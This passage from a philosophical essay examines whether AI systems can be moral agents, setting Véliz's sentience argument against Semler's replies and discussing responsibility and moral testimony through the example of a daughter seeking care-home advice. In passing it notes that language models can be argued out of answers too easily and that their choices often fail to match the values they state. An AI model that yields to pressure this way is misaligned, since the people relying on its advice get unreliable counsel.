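Semler challenges that concession, arguing that a machine acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right. Neither the belief nor the desire has to involve a feeling, just as people can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything in particular. The argument shows that a machine could in principle act for moral reasons. It is harder to say whether today's language models do, partly because their choices often fail to match the values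 they state.

### Whether ethics needs feeling

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a machine cannot be a moral agent without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a moral person but feels nothing. Véliz thinks it could not understand what hurting someone means, because that requires knowing what pain is like, and that nothing could matter to it. On this view, if a robot without feelings offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms trigger an instruction but give the robot no reason to help.

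Véliz wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This part of the case now looks weaker, because users can change language models' answers by arguing with them, sometimes too easily. Véliz could accept this and still say that the model does not care about the reasons it responds to.

Semler answers that a machine could know some things about pain without feeling it, such as that people in pain want it to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. Similarly, a blind person cannot see red but can still have the concept and use it correctly. People rely on the same kind of knowledge when they think about someone else's pain. Semler concludes that this knowledge is enough for a machine to know its obligations and how to meet them.

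Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral judgement needs emotion. Sentimentalists, following David Hume, think it does. Véliz takes from Hume the premise that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Rationalists, following Immanuel Kant, think reason can work out what is right and that its conclusions bind every rational being, regardless of what it feels. The sentimentalists' best point is that a moral judgement is supposed to guide action. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes such judgements as the point "where thought becomes practical". A system that reached perfect verdicts but was never moved by them would be missing something important.

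Both sides cite people with unusual emotions as evidence. Psychopaths can discuss right and wrong fluently but show little guilt or sympathy, which Véliz takes as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate about morality, so empathy is not necessary. Elisa Aaltola replied that there are two kinds of empathy. In her view, autistic people have difficulty working out what others feel but do share their feelings, while psychopaths can work out what others feel but don't share it, so sharing feelings may be the kind of empathy that matters. Semler thinks psychopaths might instead fully understand morality but not be motivated by it.

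These cases don't settle the question for people, and they are even weaker evidence about machines. Perhaps a child has to feel sympathy to learn which facts about a situation matter. But a language model learns from text written by people who felt sympathy, so it might pick up much of their sensitivity to those facts without sharing the feeling.

### Reasoning well, being responsible and deserving deference

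Véliz's main conclusion is about who should be held responsible for the harm a machine does. Whether a model can reason well about ethics and whether people should follow its advice are separate questions.

Imagine that a few weeks after the fall, the woman asks a model whether her father should move into a care home. It asks whether he had fallen before and what help he could get at home. It points out that she has described her own exhaustion in detail but has not mentioned what he wants. Then it suggests a month of daily visits from a carer and explains what would make a move the better choice. This is good work by the standards researchers apply to moral reasoning.

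Suppose he falls again in the second week. If the advice was negligent, the woman could reasonably blame the company that sold it, and she might also blame the carer or herself. Blaming the model would achieve little, because it cannot make amends. Véliz fears that blaming machines would let the people who build and deploy them escape responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but has no moral responsibility.

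Not everyone agrees. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to interpret people's blame and respond to it properly. That would be a good reason to criticise a robot, since criticism might improve it, but a system can improve in response to blame without deserving it. Semler goes further, holding that a machine without consciousness could deserve praise for acting on a moral reason, even though praising it to make it happy would be pointless.

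Whether the woman should defer to the model depends on what she asks. On the night of the fall, she needed to know whether confusion after a fall is urgent. If the model is reliable about medicine, she could sensibly take its word, as she would a nurse's. The care home question is harder because the answer depends on how much her father's independence should count against his safety. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* discusses the philosopher Robert Hopkins's view that another person's word may give us moral knowledge, but that we should not act on it without grasping the reasons for ourselves. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys other explanations of what might be wrong with such trust, including possible damage to one's character.

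*testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, replies that these arguments show only that relying on moral testimony is less than ideal, not that ignoring reliable advice would be better. This is convincing when the alternative is a worse decision. But the model has never met her father, and she will have to explain the decision to him.

She can also use the advice without deferring to it, by judging the model's reasons herself. Those reasons may be good even if they didn't produce the model's answer. An unfaithful explanation is a bigger problem if she wants to rely on the verdict alone, because it gives her little evidence about whether the model will be right.

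The three answers can also differ in other ways. A well-tested checklist for head injuries deserves deference, although it doesn't reason. If the woman's brother says "put him in a home" without thinking about it, he is responsible for his advice, but she has no reason to follow it.

### What evidence could change

Evidence could change several of these positions. De Regt and Hills describe abilities that researchers can test. Better methods for looking inside models could show how often they reach an answer by applying a principle rather than a shortcut. Laboratories can measure how often results that pass their checks later turn out to be wrong.

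Some arguments about feeling also make predictions. Véliz suggests that a machine will always follow imperfect substitutes for morality. If its programmers tell it not to make people cry, for example, it will object to vaccinating children until someone adds an exception. A language model that had to be corrected for each new kind of case would support her prediction. One that kept handling unfamiliar cases well would count against it, though not against her view that the model isn't a moral agent.

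Other disagreements are about what "understanding" means. A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience, so no test of its behaviour could reveal whether it understands. It does understand under the functional definition in *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024), but not under a definition that requires conscious experience. People who choose different definitions can still agree on everything a model will do. With a functional definition, it is hard to decide what performance is enough. Researchers used chess as a proxy for understanding for nearly 50 years, then abandoned it for harder tests.

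Véliz's position combines conceptual and factual claims. Her claim that moral agency requires sentience is largely about what moral agency is. Her claim that language models are not sentient is factual, although there is no agreed way to test it. She also makes a prediction about people, that treating language models as agents would let companies avoid blame, which courts and regulators may soon test.

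Whether the woman should decide about the care home herself is a moral question. People could agree on all the facts about the model and on what every word means, and still answer it differently.
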